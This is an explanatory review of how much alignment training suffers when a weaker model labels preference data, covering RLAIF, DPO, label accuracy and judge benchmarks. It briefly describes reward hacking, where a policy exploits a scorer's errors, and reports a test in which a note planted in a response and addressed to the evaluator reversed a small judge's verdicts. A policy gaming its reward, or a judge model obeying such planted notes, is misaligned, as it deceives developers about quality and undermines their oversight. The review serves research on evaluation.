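# How much alignment data quality depends on the capability of the model that labels it

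## What does a labelling model do, and how is the loss from a weaker one measured?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions, answer usefully and decline harmful requests. This later stage, called alignment training, relies on judgements about which responses are good. People once supplied nearly all of these judgements, but other language models now supply many of them, largely because they cost less. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that labelling by a model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

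The labeller is the model that supplies the training signal, and the policy is the model that learns from it. The obvious choice of labeller is a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, which users can usually access only through a company's paid service. The alternative is a smaller model, or an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run under a licence. How much worse the policy gets when one of these replaces a frontier model depends on what the labeller does, and the reported loss also depends on how it is measured.

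### From one prompt to a trained policy

Suppose the prompt is a long forum post with a request to summarise it. The policy has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given responses by raising the probability it assigns to them. The policy produces two different summaries, and the labeller has to pick one.

Lee and colleagues prompted the labelling model with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the post, the two summaries and a closing cue for the answer. They took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next output and rescaled them to sum to one, giving, for example, 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second. Language models, especially small ones, tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. This produces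 a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training on such judgements instead of human ones is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

A preference pair records which response won and nothing about why. To turn many such records into a score, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ at

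$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

The older way to use preference pairs is to train a reward model, a network that gives any single response a numerical score. Developers typically take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs one number, and adjust the network to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all the pairs. This loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores well below. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards high-scoring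 responses. A penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model. For any reward function, the policy that best satisfies the penalised objective has an exact formula, and the formula can be turned round to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities. One awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), written here for a single preference pair:

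$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(\text{chosen}) - g(\text{rejected})\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ given the prompt, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The quantity $g$ measures how much the policy's probability for a response has changed since training began. The loss falls when the chosen response has gained more, relative to its starting probability, than the rejected one. At the start of training, $g$ is zero for both responses and the loss is 0.693. If the policy then doubles the probability of the chosen summary and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.626. Every update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The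 labeller only decides which summary is chosen and which is rejected, so a wrong label pushes both probabilities in the wrong direction.

### The four jobs

Ranking finished responses, as in the example, is the narrowest labelling job, since none of the labeller's own prose reaches the policy. In one variant, *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had the labeller score each response separately from 0 to 9 and built the pairs from the gaps between scores.

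A labeller can also write responses, to be used as SFT targets or as one of the two candidates in a preference pair. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024), a "teacher" model wrote the SFT targets and one response in each pair, while the model in training wrote the other. A writer's limits pass to the policy more directly than a ranker's do, because the policy learns from the writer's actual words.

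Writing critiques and edits is a separate task, and the best-known method for it comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Constitutional AI*. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then ask the model how its answer is harmful, and it writes a critique saying that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they ask for a rewrite, and the model advises against getting into the wifi. The cycle can repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random from a short written list, the "constitution". The final rewrites become SFT targets. In a second stage, a model picks the better of two responses according to one of the principles, and those picks, mixed with human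 labels for helpfulness, train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Because the pipeline combines editing and ranking, its overall result doesn't show how good a model has to be at either.

In the last of the four jobs, the labeller scores the policy's responses during training. Lee and colleagues call their version direct RLAIF. They prompt the labeller to rate each new response from 1 to 10, weight each possible rating by the probability the labeller assigns to it, add these up, and rescale the sum to lie between −1 and 1. A labeller that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8 thus gives 7.5 before rescaling. They wanted to avoid the staleness that arises when a reward model learns from the early policy's responses and the policy then starts to write differently. Live scoring removes that problem, but if the labeller overrates some type of response, every update makes that type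 more common. This can lead to reward hacking, where measured reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A reward model fitted to the labeller's rankings carries a similar but less direct risk. DPO on a fixed set of pairs uses no scorer during training, though heavy training on flawed pairs can still harm the policy.

Published comparisons often change two of these jobs at once, or change one job along with something else. Many open models of 2023 were trained first on text written by GPT-3.5 and then on rankings by the stronger GPT-4. The ranking step got the credit for the improvement, but it also used the better labeller, and Sharma and colleagues built their study around that mismatch. Similarly, He and colleagues argue that an improvement credited to better annotation in a preference dataset may come from different prompts or better responses.

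*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) compares labellers ranging from a 125-million-parameter model to GPT-4, but it has a different confound. The small model was first trained on human preference labels from the same dataset, whereas GPT-4 was only prompted. Size and task training changed together, so the comparison with GPT-4 cannot separate their effects. Lee and colleagues used a cleaner design, replacing a large labeller with one the same size as the policy and leaving the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

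### What "weaker" can mean

A "weaker" labeller may be smaller, open-weight, or less capable at the task at hand, and a model can have one of these properties without the others.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but very large ones need data-centre hardware to run, so the open licence helps a research group that wants a cheap labeller less than it might seem. For example, in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and which Moonshot described as the world's largest open-weight system (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the weights became public on 26 July and that the model uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time.

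A model's size is an imperfect guide to its skill. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, the scores of nine open-weight models rose with parameter count (a correlation of 0.82). But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models at the trillion-parameter scale with about half as many parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3, a model of the same size, because of further training alone. Size can be an even worse guide to skill at labelling. On RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two responses, He and colleagues cite a score of 94.3 for a specialised reward model with 27 billion parameters and 84.0 for the general-purpose Llama 3.1 with 70 billion.

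Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and late May 2026. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scored 150.0. Their uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. The original GPT-4 of March 2023, the "strong" labeller in much of the literature, scored 126.0, below the 140.8 of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. An experiment from 2023 or 2024 that found GPT-4 indispensable would therefore be evidence that labelling needed a level of capability that open-weight models now have.

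Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading labs do not always release their best systems. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The index does not measure labelling, so the lag in labelling could be shorter or longer.

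### Four yardsticks and their faults

The simplest measure is label accuracy against people, which is the share of pairs where the labeller picks the same response as a human annotator. It is easy to compute but also easy to misread. For summaries, Lee and colleagues counted only pairs on which the annotators had been highly confident, which leaves out the close calls where labellers are most likely to differ. The measure also counts choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal summaries as heavily as choosing a terrible one. Human annotators also make mistakes. When Tao and Li looked at cases where their small labeller contradicted the human choice, they found that nearly half of the labeller's picks were of higher quality.

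Agreement with a stronger judge uses a more capable model's labels as the reference instead of human labels, which makes very large samples affordable. But the judge's biases, including any towards length or tidy formatting, are then treated as correct, and a labeller scores lower when it is right and the judge is wrong.

Benchmark scores of the trained policy come closer to what developers care about. AlpacaEval, a common choice, has a language model compare the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed reference model and reports how often the policy wins. Such scores can contradict label accuracy. When He and colleagues trained policies on labels from the two models with RewardBench scores of 94.3 and 84.0, the lower-scoring labeller produced the better policy, by 1.4 points on average. The two labellers differed in kind as well as in accuracy, so the result is stronger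 evidence about RewardBench than about the value of accurate labels. Humans can make the comparisons instead of a model, but they have biases too. Lee and colleagues noticed that their reinforcement-trained policies wrote longer answers, which may sway a human reader, but the policies kept their advantage over SFT after a correction for length.

A gold judge, a model whose scores are treated as the truth, allows more control. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge and had it label 100,000 pairs. They trained weaker reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised policies against the weaker models, and tracked the gold score, which was never part of the training reward. Because the truth is defined in advance, the experimenter can measure the loss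 at every stage of training. The gold score typically rises and then falls during optimisation, a pattern that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes as its starting point. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the set-up does not capture any errors the gold model makes about what people want. They also noted that reward models resemble one another, so a policy that exploits an error shared by the weak judge and the gold judge will appear to improve.

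The same worry is more serious when one model both labels the training data and evaluates the result. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used one model for both, with the same prompt template, so that the training and evaluation criteria would match. That is reasonable for their question of whether ranking adds anything to imitation. But when GPT-4 is compared with a weaker labeller, using GPT-4 as the evaluator biases the result towards GPT-4 and makes the loss from replacing it look larger than it is.

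Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much LLM judges favour models trained on their own responses. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each respond to 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of responses, and then used the three teachers to judge the students' answers. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6%. If the students were evenly matched, that would mean each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins and the other student about 38%. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the effect depends on the models involved.

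Leakage also depends on whether the labeller writes responses or ranks them. When the same labellers only ranked responses, and the policy learned from the rankings through DPO, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell to 5.2%. Circular evaluation is therefore a bigger threat to studies of which model writes the responses than to studies of which model ranks them. Using a different judge from the same model series helped only partly, since leakage was still 8.9% for students trained on text from another model in the series. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematical ones.

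## How much more accurate are the labels of more capable models?

The published accuracy gaps between more and less capable models depend at least as much on the pairs of answers being compared as on the models chosen. On ordinary chat questions, a model with 4 billion parameters picks the answer people prefer almost as often as a much larger model does. The gap can approach 30 percentage points when the labeller has to work out which of two answers is correct. Most published figures fall between these extremes.

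### PaLM 2 at three sizes

Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model family, on pairs of summaries. The largest, PaLM 2 L, picked the same summary as the human annotators in 78.0% of pairs, compared with 73.8% for PaLM 2 S and 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS. Guessing gives 50%, so the smallest model had less than half of the largest one's advantage over chance. Detailed instructions and a request to reason first raised PaLM 2 L's agreement with the annotators by only 1.9 points over the plainest prompt. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered it by 7.6 points, more than the 4.2-point difference between PaLM 2 L and PaLM 2 S.

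The researchers suggest that position bias partly explains the size effect. When they swapped the order of the two summaries, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, compared with 21% for S and 18% for L. In those cases, XS almost always chose the summary shown second, while L usually chose the one shown first. Averaging over both orders cancels the overall bias but doesn't strengthen a model's weak preference between the summaries themselves.

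A rough estimate of how much this could explain assumes that, after averaging, each model is right half the time on pairs where position decided its choice. To reach its overall score, XS must then have been right on 79% of the remaining pairs, compared with 80% for S and 84% for L. The gap between the largest and smallest models falls from 15 points to 5. This probably overestimates XS, because averaging should recover some signal and the pairs it judged consistently were probably easier.

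Position bias remains common in newer models. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks and found that averaging over both orders of the responses raised mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5%. Large models also show the bias when the responses are nearly alike. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The most consistent model still gave inconsistent verdicts in 24% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

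Lee and colleagues also trained a policy on labels from PaLM 2 XS, a labeller of the policy's own size. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to those of the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for a policy trained on labels from PaLM 2 L. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), though the smaller labeller may still have made the policy slightly worse. The gap narrowed at each step of the pipeline, from 15 points in label accuracy to 8 in reward model accuracy on held-out human choices (66.4% against 74.2%) and 3 in policy win rate. This trend is only suggestive, because the measures and samples differ. When PaLM 2 XS instead scored responses directly during the policy's training, the resulting policy beat the SFT model 74% of the time, so how developers use a labeller can matter as much as its size.

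### Why agreement with people has a ceiling

PaLM 2 L disagreed with people on 22% of pairs, but some of those mistakes were the people's. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, that a human annotator picks it with probability $h$ and the model with probability $a$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

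If $h = 0.75$, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with the annotator on 0.675 + 0.025 = 70% of pairs. A model that is right 80% of the time agrees on 0.60 + 0.05 = 65%, and even a perfect model reaches only 75%. The formula can also be written as $(1-h) + a(2h-1)$. Here $2h-1 = 0.5$, so human error makes the difference in agreement between two labellers half the difference in their accuracy. Detecting the halved difference takes roughly four times as many pairs.

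The same arithmetic applies to two people. If each is right 75% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, which is less often than either would agree with the 80%-accurate model. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time and that the annotators agreed with each other 66% of the time. Treating the 65% as GPT-4's accuracy would therefore underestimate it.

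For the summaries, Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that annotators agree with each other 73–77% of the time. If two equally good annotators agree on 75% of pairs, each is right about 85% of the time. Correcting for the annotators' errors would raise the accuracy of the three PaLM 2 models to about 90%, 84% and 68%, and widen the gap between the best and worst from 15 points to 22. The proper correction is probably smaller, because the test used only pairs where the annotators had been confident.

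All of this assumes that the model and the annotator make independent errors. If both favour longer responses, for example, they will agree more often without either being more accurate. The formula also assumes that one response is better, which may not be true in matters of taste. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 LLM judges for overall verdicts and for comparisons on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and every judge with a consistent view on insight found it more insightful. They disagreed about which quality mattered more, and neither side had made an error that a more capable model would avoid.

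### Where the gap is widest

Benchmarks with known answers avoid the limit that human error puts on measured accuracy. JudgeBench pairs a correct response with an incorrect one on questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell which response follows the instructions, and includes pairs in which the worse response looks better. RewardBench 2 mostly involves choosing the best of four responses, so guessing scores about 25%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several current models on all three benchmarks, and some of them on human votes from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The figures are percentages of correct choices, except on MT-Bench, where they are percentages of agreement with the voters.

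| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | MT-Bench votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | not run |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 | not run |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 84.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 | not run |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 81.5 |

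Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 leads the open-weight Qwen3.5-4B by 19 points on JudgeBench but by less than 2 on the MT-Bench votes. Noise in the human votes cannot explain all of the difference between these gaps, since halving the 19-point gap would still leave more than 9 points. On everyday chat answers, Qwen3.5-4B either judges about as well as GPT-5.6 or matches the voters' tastes about as closely. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheaper of the two Anthropic models, scores only a few points above Qwen3.5-4B on JudgeBench, so using a paid model does not guarantee accurate labels.

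The 4-billion-parameter model scores 18 points higher on JudgeBench when it reasons before giving a verdict, which matches GPT-5.6's score without reasoning. Much of the small model's deficit on questions with a correct answer therefore comes from answering without reasoning first. However, reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgement on a laptop, and Subramanian tested this version with the responses shown in only one order.

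A frontier model can also help a weak judge without labelling any pairs. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer for each prompt, then asked small, fast judges whether each response agreed with it. This raised the JudgeBench score of one judge, the open-weight Kev-4B, from 66.6% to 88.0%. All responses to a prompt can share one reference, so using this method with Jev, another fast judge, to choose among 16 responses cost about a sixteenth as much as having GPT-5.6 reason about them all. The method suits questions with a definite final answer. On RewardBench 2, which covers more kinds of request, references lowered the scores of the strongest fast judges.

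Weaker models have the most trouble with pairs in which the worse response looks better on the surface. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the 50 open-weight judges tested by Mukherjee and Sitaram chose the better response only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing, although their median score on easy pairs was 89%. The models' internal activations still held useful information, since a small classifier trained on them reached 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that when models generate their verdicts as text, surface cues sway larger models less. Deliberate manipulation can also mislead a weak judge. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the wrong response, Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning reversed 77.3% of its correct verdicts, compared with 0.4%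 for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Size, generation and open weights

Accuracy rises steeply with size among the smallest models and then levels off. Cao and colleagues tested judges with published parameter counts on 11,765 pairs from 17 datasets, most of them labelled by people or by other models. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 47.9% at 0.8 billion parameters to 63.8% at 4 billion and 70.8% at 27 billion. The versions with 122 and 397 billion parameters scored about 69%. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, scored highest, at 72.7%.

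This plateau is partly due to the test itself. Noise in the reference labels narrows the differences between scores, and the two largest Qwen models use only 10 and 17 billion parameters at a time. The researchers also chose pairs on which the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave the same verdict in both orders, which may inflate that model's score. The lowest score is below 50% partly because unreadable verdicts counted as errors. *EvoLM* (2026) found a similarly steep rise among the smallest models when judges applied written criteria. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3 models rose from 22.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 67.6% at 14 billion, although the most accurate judges did not produce the best policies.

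A newer small model can replace an older large one as a judge. To choose a judge for preference training, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compared Qwen3-235B, which takes four server nodes to run, with the later Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one. It adopted the smaller model, which scored higher on JudgeBench (84.0% to 77.5%) and about the same on RewardBench 2 (76.5% to 76.1%). But another small model, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 10 points lower than Qwen3-235B on RewardBench 2, mostly because it did badly on questions with several equally good answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were not reliably more consistent when the wording of the judging prompt changed.

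The largest open-weight models are now nearly as accurate as closed ones. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on the demanding task of deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 89.7%. The larger open-weight judges came within 4 points of it, and small open models were about 20 points behind. *OSReward* describes 90% as a common threshold for a training reward, so even the best judge would fall just short.

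Small open models are accurate enough to label answers that are easy to check. In *SLMJury* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 matched the reference verdict 89.6% of the time across eight benchmarks, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched it 87.8% of the time. However, the accuracy of some model families differed by nearly 40 points between mathematical and general questions, which these averages don't show.

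### Small judges trained on the task

All of these comparisons use models that received only a prompt. Training a small judge on human choices can reverse the ranking, as Ai and colleagues showed with their advertising pairs. They kept the question, answer and advertisement the same within each of 258 conversations and changed only the advertisement's position, placing it before, early in, late in or after the answer. Annotators compared two versions at a time on six questions, including which read more smoothly and which they preferred overall, and could choose a tie.

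The best of the eight large models matched the annotators on 48.1% of judgements when the advertisement carried a sponsorship label and 50.3% when it did not. With three possible answers, guessing would score about 33%. Before training, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, scored below all eight, at 40.3% and 36.5%. After DPO on human judgements from other conversations, it scored 50.5% and 55.8%, higher than any of the large models or a majority vote among them.

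Nearly all the large models preferred the advertisement at the end of the answer, whether or not it was labelled. People also preferred the end when it was labelled, but preferred a late position within the answer when it was not. Capability helped little here because the prompt contained no information about what readers liked. But the trained judge was still wrong on almost half of the judgements, and it needed human labels, the expense that AI labelling is meant to avoid. The experiment also doesn't show how well a large model would do after the same training.

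In two other experiments, training narrowed the accuracy gap between smaller and larger judges. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter judge of scientific papers from 58.1% to 77.3% and that of a 30-billion-parameter judge from 69.7% to 82.7%, so the gap fell from 11.6 points to 5.4. The larger judge also overtook GPT-5.4 Thinking. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on about 35,000 labelled pairs from the same 17 datasets, which raised its accuracy from 63.8% to 72.9%, level with Kimi K3, which was not fine-tuned. The 27-billion-parameter version reached 75.7% after fine-tuning, so its lead over the smaller one shrank from 7 points to less than 3.

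Cao and colleagues also tried a lighter method. They kept each judge's comparisons on the 87 attributes and used the reference labels only to fit each attribute's weight. Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Some of a labeller's apparent inaccuracy therefore comes from weighting the attributes differently from the reference labels, which a few hundred labels per dataset can partly correct.

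Prompting is also limited because people cannot put all of their preferences into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected real-world choices such as paper acceptances, story votes and merged code. They compared models trained directly on the texts and choices with models that received only scores on written criteria. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The size and family of the judges that applied the criteria did not explain the shortfall. For work such as humour or peer review, a more capable labeller with a better prompt may still miss something that a small model can learn from examples.

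### When judges agree with one another

Researchers who lack human labels often check one labeller against others. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight gpt-oss-120b to annotate 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law. The model recorded whether each answer attempted the question, whether the supplied passages supported it, and whether it was correct and complete. A fixed rule turned those annotations into preference pairs. A panel of four LLM judges, including gpt-oss-120b, then annotated the answers. With the panel's annotations, the same answer was preferred in 91.7% of the original pairs, and the preference reversed in 1.2%.

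So few reversals suggest that the choice of judge had little effect on this dataset, probably because the annotation split a vague question about quality into concrete ones. A lawyer might still disagree with the models, even though they mostly agreed with each other.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared how closely models agree with one another and with people, using answers in eight Indian languages that were each rated by three people and five models. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation among models (0.356) was about the same as among people (0.357), but the correlation between models and people was only 0.207, or 58% of the correlation among people. For task quality, which had verifiable constraints, the equivalent figure was 88%. Adding more models to the panel moved the average rating towards the models' shared view but did not reduce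 its distance from the human view.

More accurate judges can also share more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 with five open-weight models of at most 9 billion parameters. On RewardBench pairs the frontier models averaged 92% accuracy and the small ones 66%, a gap that reflects the small models' age as well as their size. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.56 among the frontier models and 0.20 among the small ones. For $n$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$, the researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

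$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Three frontier judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. If a study treats one frontier model's labels as correct, agreement from another adds little evidence that they are.

Errors overlapped much less between the two groups, with a correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench. The accuracy gap was also much smaller on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of pairs about safety, at 71% for the three frontier models and 65% for the small ones. A majority vote among six frontier and five small models was right 71.3% of the time on that set, compared with 68.0% for a vote among the three frontier models alone. On RewardBench, where the small models were far less accurate, the three frontier models alone did better than the mixed group, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%.

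## How much does the trained model lose when a weaker model ranks the responses?

A less accurate labeller doesn't always produce a worse policy. When researchers keep the prompts and responses fixed and change only the labeller, the policy's average score usually moves by about a point or less, and sometimes the policy trained on the weaker labeller's rankings scores higher. However, most of these experiments used either strong models from 2024 or very small models trained for the task. The losses also look larger relative to the modest improvement from preference training.

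### Five judges, one set of responses

The cleanest comparison comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), in which the Allen Institute for AI needed a judge for its open models of the same name. The researchers drew 10,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. Five models labeled the same responses, and the researchers trained a separate policy with DPO on each set of labels.

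In the Tülu 3 pipeline, a judge rates each of the four responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The pipeline takes the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from those with lower means. Changing the judge can therefore change which two responses are paired, as well as which of them is preferred.

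| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 64.3 | 0.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.1 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 0.7 |
| PopQA (facts) | 30.1 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 30.4 | 30.2 | 0.3 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 66.3 | 67.4 | 66.4 | 66.2 | 66.6 | 1.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 1.7 |
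| HumanEval+ (code, stricter tests) | 80.7 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.3 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 0.7 |
| DROP (reading) | 62.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 62.1 | 2.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 0.8 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 60.4 | 59.0 | 59.9 | 60.1 | 58.2 | 2.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 20.6 | 21.5 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 2.9 |
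| Safety | 62.7 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 1.2 |
| **Average** | **57.3** | **57.2** | **57.0** | **56.9** | **56.6** | **0.7** |

The best and worst averages are 0.7 points apart. The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B came within 0.1 of GPT-4o, and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini came within 0.4. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o for their final pipeline because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast.

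Each judge's score comes from a single run, so it is hard to tell how much of this small spread comes from the judges rather than chance. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval but tests the answers more strictly, yet the policy trained on Llama 3.1 70B's labels scored lowest on one and highest on the other. On AlpacaEval 2, a win rate near 20% over 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance alone could produce gaps of 2 or 3 points.

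More than half of the average gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B comes from two of the twelve benchmarks, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, which test how well a model follows instructions and answers ordinary requests. Preference training is meant to improve those skills and has less effect on others, such as recalling facts, so the average over all twelve understates any loss in the skills it targets.

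In a separate test of training settings, an early Tülu 3 model scored 55.7 before preference training and 57.3 after training with the best settings and UltraFeedback's own labels. If the judge comparison started from a similar model, GPT-4o's labels added about 1.6 points and Llama 3.1 70B's about 0.9. Using Llama, the lowest-scoring judge, would then have lost over 40% of the benefit, although that percentage is very uncertain because both gains are so small. Training for three passes over the data instead of one, with the other settings unchanged, lowered the average score by 3.9 points, a much larger effect than the choice of judge had.

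The comparison is good evidence that open-weight models could replace GPT-4o for ranking in 2024. But all five judges were capable models for their time, so it doesn't show how much the trained model loses when the labeller is weak.

### Labels from a model with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li tested much weaker labellers on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowd workers marked which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. Removing long examples left about 100,000 training pairs. In the main experiment, they kept the human labels for half of the pairs and hid them for the other half.

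Their main labeller was OPT-125M, a 2022 language model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it to imitate the chosen responses in the labelled half, then trained it on the labelled pairs with DPO. A model trained this way can rank responses without generating text. For each unlabelled pair, they calculated the ratio of each response's probability after DPO to its probability before DPO, and marked the response with the higher ratio as chosen. If DPO had tripled the probability of one response and doubled that of the other, they would mark the first as chosen, even if the second was still more probable.

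The small model agreed with the hidden human labels on 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li then trained larger policies on its labels, first with SFT on the responses it had chosen, then with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same policies on the same pairs using the human labels instead. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold judge, scored the responses of both sets of policies.

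| Policy | Gold reward, small model's labels | Gold reward, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |

On TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts and summaries, all four OPT policies also scored higher when trained on the small model's labels, by 0.20 to 0.58 points. On HH-RLHF, two other gold reward models gave the same ordering.

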